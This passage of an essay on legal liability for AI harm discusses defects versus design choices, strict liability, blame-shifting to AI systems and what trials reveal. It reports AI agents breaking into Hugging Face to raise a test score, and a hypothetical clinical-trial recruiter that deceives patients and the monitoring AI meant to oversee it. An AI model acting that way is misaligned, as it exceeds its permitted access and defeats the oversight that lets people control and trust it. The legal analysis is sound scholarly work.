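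That argument is persuasive for a fraud detector that can't detect fraud. But Raji and colleagues thought in 2022 that it was far too early to worry about humans losing control of AI, because such fears assumed that the systems worked. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were good at hacking, and the argument is less persuasive for systems like these.

### An engineer's defect and a lawyer's

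To an engineer, a defect is any behaviour the makers did not want. A court finds a defect only if the product failed to meet a legal standard, such as the safety an ordinary consumer expects or the safety of a reasonably available alternative design. A model's unwanted behaviour is therefore not always a legal defect.

Chatbots, for example, sometimes invent court cases, and judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that some of those lawyers blamed the unpredictable "black box", but argues that fabrication can be a calculable result of the model's architecture and the user's input, and is therefore a foreseeable engineering risk. For now, that argument mostly hurts the lawyers, because whoever signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, and courts have no settled doctrine for making the vendor pay. The user therefore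 bears the cost even though nearly everyone agrees that the model is flawed.

Juries can also find fault with a product that works as its engineers intended. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a suit over social media's effects on a young user, the judge let claims proceed over design choices, including beauty filters and features that maximise engagement. Such engagement features are not malfunctioning when they keep a teenager scrolling, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

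### Harm from a model that works

Hilbert describes a health-care algorithm that helped decide which American patients got extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they had it predict past spending on care instead. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify. The mistake was the designers' choice of what to predict, since the software found what they had told it to look for.

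Decisions about price, speed and access can cause harm even when nobody has made a technical mistake. Suppose a developer's model accurately answers expert questions about viruses. The developer could sell it only to laboratories it has checked, but it earns $30 million a year more by selling to anyone with a credit card. The model works as intended, and one customer uses its answers to start an outbreak. A plaintiff could call the missing customer checks a design defect, but her real complaint is about the developer's choice of customers.

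The timing of a release is even harder to describe as a defect. If a company released a model in March, knowing that its filter for dangerous questions would be ready in July, a court could call the March version defective because a safer one was coming. But if the only reason to wait was to learn more about the model's abilities, the model would have been the same in July, and the company's fault, if any, was in not waiting.

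People who call such harms malfunctions have to use the word very loosely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists misleading advertising under "risks from malfunctions", although the advertiser is at fault.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to separate a model's flaw from its developer's choice. Hilbert notes that the company running the test had deliberately switched off the safety classifiers to measure the system's raw ability. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions that the system took over four and a half days, all to raise its score. The system misbehaved, but it was pursuing the goal its developer had set, under conditions the developer had chosen. A plaintiff suing for negligence would not have to say whether the flaw was in the model or in the test.

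### Who made the flaw?

Hilbert argues that the harm an AI system does always leads back to human choices. Somebody chooses what the system should optimise and what data to train it on, another company may decide where to use it, a user writes the prompt, and the companies are supposed to monitor what happens afterwards. Even a chatbot that learns from unlabelled text learns to predict the next word because researchers chose that goal. He would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was, and divide the damages accordingly.

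This is a good answer to a company that says the machine did it. It does not show that the developer in particular should pay, since, as Hilbert says, "it takes a village to raise an AI". In Weil's clinical trial example, the drug company told the system to recruit patients and didn't check its messages. Raji and colleagues describe a case where the customer caused most of the problem. In one year, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. The supplier could have added warnings or blocked bad images, but it did not choose the photographs.

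Tracing a model's behaviour to a choice also does not show that the choice was wrong. Training a model to predict text is deliberate, but it is very different from deciding to deceive patients. Hilbert accepts that unforeseeable behaviour reduces responsibility, and lists proving fault inside an opaque model among the problems that existing law does not solve.

According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people usually blame a machine's operator for what it does, and sometimes blame the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. That works for a lathe, but nobody can write a complete specification for a model that will talk to anyone about anything. The paper also points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The developer may then be the only party left to sue, which is a practical reason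 to hold it liable whether or not the model was defective.

### "Nobody knows how to fix it"

A developer may avoid liability even if everyone agrees that it made a flawed model, because the plaintiff may be unable to identify a safer design. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), "strict" product liability has moved closer to negligence in cases about designs and warnings. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the difficulty of finding and correcting a design defect in an AI system as the alignment problem "viewed from a liability perspective".

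Judge Learned Hand's formula shows how much harm can go uncompensated when AI harm is treated as a defect. A company is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Courts make much the same comparison when deciding whether a design is defective. Suppose a system's expected harm is $20 million, and filters and human review costing $2 million would reduce it to $15 million. A version without them is probably defective, since they cost less than the $5 million of harm they would prevent. But if the developer installs them and nobody knows of any further precaution, it owes nothing for the remaining $15 million. The less researchers know about making models safe, the larger that remainder is likely to be.

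The alternative design a plaintiff proposes does not have to be a perfectly aligned model. *Operational Agency* (2026) counts content filters, human oversight and a ban on creating certain sub-agents as possible precautions, and treats safeguards that users can easily get around as an unreasonable design choice if sturdier ones were feasible. Raji and colleagues describe a similar idea from the law professor Bryan Choi, who compares bugs in complex software to car crashes because neither can be entirely prevented. Courts dealt with crashes by asking whether the car made the injuries worse. A court could likewise accept that a model will sometimes misbehave and ask whether the developer had limited what the model could reach.

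This would help against a developer that gave its system far too much freedom, but it would help less when the system gets around the safeguard. In one version of Weil's clinical trial, the obvious safer design is already in place, with a second AI system to monitor the recruiter, but the recruiter deceives that system too.

Courts can also infer a defect from the accident itself when "a product fails to perform its manifestly intended function". Raji and colleagues thought this malfunction doctrine could apply to AI. It suits a fraud detector that accuses innocent people. But the system in the clinical trial did recruit volunteers, so the developer would argue that it performed its function, though by means nobody had authorised. Ramakrishnan's own malfunction rule avoids this argument because it depends on what the system did, not on whether it served its purpose.

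A developer that tells a court the problem is unsolved also admits that it released a system it could not make safe, which helps a plaintiff argue that the release itself was careless.

### Danger without a defect

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require a defect. The owner of a tiger that bites a neighbour is liable even if nothing is wrong with the tiger, and a blaster is liable for rock thrown through a window even if the dynamite worked properly. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* treats a design defect as a key element of this kind of claim too, but the *Restatement* lists no such element. The developer's admission that nobody knows how to make the model safe helps the plaintiff here too, because it is evidence that reasonable care does not remove the danger.

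The argument for making the developer pay is then that it chose to run a system that could seriously hurt people however careful the developer was, and the people hurt had no say in that choice. Whoever runs such a risk for profit should pay for the harm that results. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model was flawed. It would apply to a model that does something nobody wanted, and perhaps to the virus model that gave correct answers, although in that case the developer could argue that it merely sold a product that a criminal misused.

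Whether someone who runs a risk should bear its cost is a disputed judgment about fairness or incentives. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* accepts that no-fault liability could work for AI but prefers private insurance, like the policies people already buy for car accidents and medical bills. Victims would collect quickly from their own insurers without proving anything, but strangers would have to buy cover against a developer's risks, and the developer would have no more reason to be careful unless the insurers could sue it. So even someone who agrees that the harm came from a flawed product needs a further reason to make the developer pay, which for Weil is deterrence.

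### When the machine takes the blame

A company can also try to avoid paying by describing the model as an independent actor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car crash. People may talk about the car's poor judgment though its developers or operators are responsible, and in the extreme a company could escape blame by pointing to its AI "agent". *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends plainer language because organisations decide whether to use a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept.

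*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how jurors reassign blame when they can't assign it to an AI system. The study asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of them a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI system itself, and 36% of them gave the AI some of it. They were then told that an AI system can't legally be at fault and divided the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

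Victims could lose a lot of money depending on who bears the machine's share of the blame. Suppose a juror blames the user for 50% of a $100,000 loss, the company for 30% and the machine for 20%. If the machine's share goes to the company, the victim is entitled to the full $100,000. If it goes to the victim, she gets $80,000 in most states and nothing in the few that deny damages to anyone who was even slightly at fault. If it goes to the user, she may collect little of that $20,000, because the user may be a scammer with no money.

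The experiment shows that blame can shift this way, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen in a real trial. The researchers wrote each accident so that the victim was arguably partly at fault, and participants decided alone, without lawyers to argue over the company's share. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for any careless company or user, which would protect a victim when the user can't pay but not when a juror blames the victim. They also cite earlier work by others in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm done by machines, so people who blame a machine may still want its developer to pay.

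Legislators can write statutes that treat an AI system as an agent. Illinois's SB 3444 would have extended its liability shield to harm from a model's own conduct, so a developer that met the bill's conditions could have avoided paying even though no user had done anything wrong. Ramakrishnan's rule uses a similar idea to help victims. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy also favours victims, because it leaves only human decisions to argue about.

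Other scholars also think that treating AI systems as agents could help victims. *Operational Agency* proposes treating a system as an agent for some purposes to trace fault to the people behind it. For instance, if the system was good at predicting the consequences of its actions, that would be evidence that its developer could have foreseen the harm. Hilbert thinks the law that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work also works well for companies that use an AI system, but he is unsure whether it reaches the company that trained the system. In the clinical trial, the drug company would pay, but the developer might not.

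*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes tying AI agents to special companies, called A-corps, which victims could sue without having to find the humans responsible for anonymous agents. But an A-corp's owners would normally risk only their stake in it. If an agent did $50 million of harm and its A-corp held $1 million, the victims would be $49 million short. The paper would let courts make the owners pay when an A-corp is inadequately funded. This is sensible, but someone would have to decide how much funding is adequate for an agent whose risks nobody can measure. A carelessly drafted A-corp law would protect developers from liability about as much as SB 3444 would.

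### Who chooses the repair?

Calling the harm a defect also suggests that engineers should fix it. A company that accepts the description can promise a patch, change the model and report that the matter is closed. Critics can fairly object that this leaves the remedy to the company that did the harm.

Raji and colleagues do not think liability has to follow from treating AI harm as a model defect. They recommend internal audits and better documentation, but call self-regulation "far from adequate" because companies have a conflict of interest and rarely publish what their audits find. They also list outside remedies for faulty products. The Federal Trade Commission can seek an order against misleading claims without proving that the company meant to deceive, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls. Buyers can sue for breach of warranty, though they usually recover only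 about what they paid.

Weil's position is more open to the charge. He calls alignment primarily a technical problem. He told Filan that, short of banning certain systems, policy could not prevent every good-faith mistake by a laboratory, and that its role is to align companies' incentives with everyone else's interests. Liability acts as a tax on misalignment, and the developer still decides how to respond.

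Suppose a developer would earn $90 million from a system before any payments to victims, and the system's expected harm to strangers is $100 million. The developer could cut that harm to $20 million at a cost of $60 million, some of it from lost time. The table shows the developer's expected profit from each choice.

| | Release as it is | Repair, then release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $90 million | $30 million | $0 |
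| Pays for half the harm | $40 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Pays for all the harm | −$10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Pays for all the harm, but the system earns only $70 million | −$30 million | −$10 million | $0 |

With no liability, the developer releases the system unrepaired. If the developer must pay for all the harm, the repair saves it $80 million in damages and costs $60 million, so it makes the repair. If courts hold it liable for only half the harm, the repair saves $40 million and the developer skips it.

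The last row is the best reply to the critics. If the system would earn only $70 million, a developer that pays for all the harm is better off not releasing it. Liability therefore affects whether a developer releases a system as well as which repair it chooses. It also affects what kind of system a company builds. Weil complained to Filan that a negligence court would not normally ask whether a company should have built AI for science and engineering instead of a large language model. A company that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to ask this itself, even though no outsider dictates the answer.

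The critics are still right that outsiders do not choose the repair, and the developer may prefer a cheap filter that stops only small accidents. The table also assumes that the developer can pay, a reasonable assumption at $100 million but not at $10 trillion.

### What a trial brings out

Removing fault from a lawsuit also removes much of the reason to examine how the company behaved. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, note that doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability for medical accidents, even though strict liability makes it easier for patients to win. Their explanation is that insurers pay the damages but cannot restore a doctor's reputation after a trial shows incompetence. Under strict liability, the court asks only whether the treatment caused the injury.

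Lawsuits can reveal a lot even if they never reach a verdict. Parents who sued the makers of certain cribs and car seats settled only after the companies had handed over damaging documents. The *Chicago Tribune* used these documents in an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008.

Jacob and Shapira think the loss of information is greatest for very dangerous activities, which are the most likely to face strict liability. If people expect an activity to cause accidents, they learn little from another accident and would learn more from finding out whether the company could have avoided it. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and one hopes they will cause few serious accidents, so the public could not judge them by how many they cause.

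Jacob and Shapira's main illustration is weaker than it looks, because the key findings came from a federal regulator rather than a negligence trial. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in 2016 and killed its driver, reporters blamed a blind spot in the company's cameras. Seven months later, the regulator's detailed report found no defect in the collision-avoidance system and blamed the driver, who had ignored repeated warnings. Tesla's reputation recovered. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators have limited resources and tend to prioritize the number of cases they bring and the fines they collect. That is a fair point, and no American regulator has comparable experience investigating AI accidents. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from the companies themselves and from a short inquiry conducted at OpenAI's invitation.

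Fluet and Mungan (2025), in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, modelled what outsiders can learn from different kinds of liability. They learn more from a finding of fault than from a finding of strict liability only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough, because poor evidence adds noise. In an AI case, rival experts' theories about why a model deceived somebody may be mostly noise. An email in which a manager overrules the safety team is much better evidence, but a plaintiff who does not have to prove fault has less reason to look for it.

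A plaintiff may still have reasons to look for evidence about the company's decisions under strict liability. Jacob and Shapira note that plaintiffs can sometimes plead negligence and strict liability together, and that anyone seeking punitive damages has to look into what the defendant knew. Weil's version of punitive damages would call for a similar inquiry, so much of this evidence would come out when the jury set the damages. Less of it would come out under strict liability with only compensatory damages.

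The loss would also matter less if nobody could act on the information. Jacob and Shapira give the example of a reckless hunter, whose record hikers will not look up before choosing a trail. Similarly, a stranger whose hospital loses power in an AI-driven cyberattack did not choose the developer. But the developer's customers and employees can leave, and regulators can use what a trial uncovers, so a trial over the developer's conduct could still help protect strangers.

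Legislators could recover some of the information without returning to fault-based liability. Jacob and Shapira suggest that when a fifth family sues over the same product defect, the basic details of the first four disputes should become public, even if those cases settled in secret. Waiting for a fifth lawsuit would be too late for a frontier AI developer, whose second serious accident might be catastrophic, so a statute for AI would have to make the records public after the first accident.
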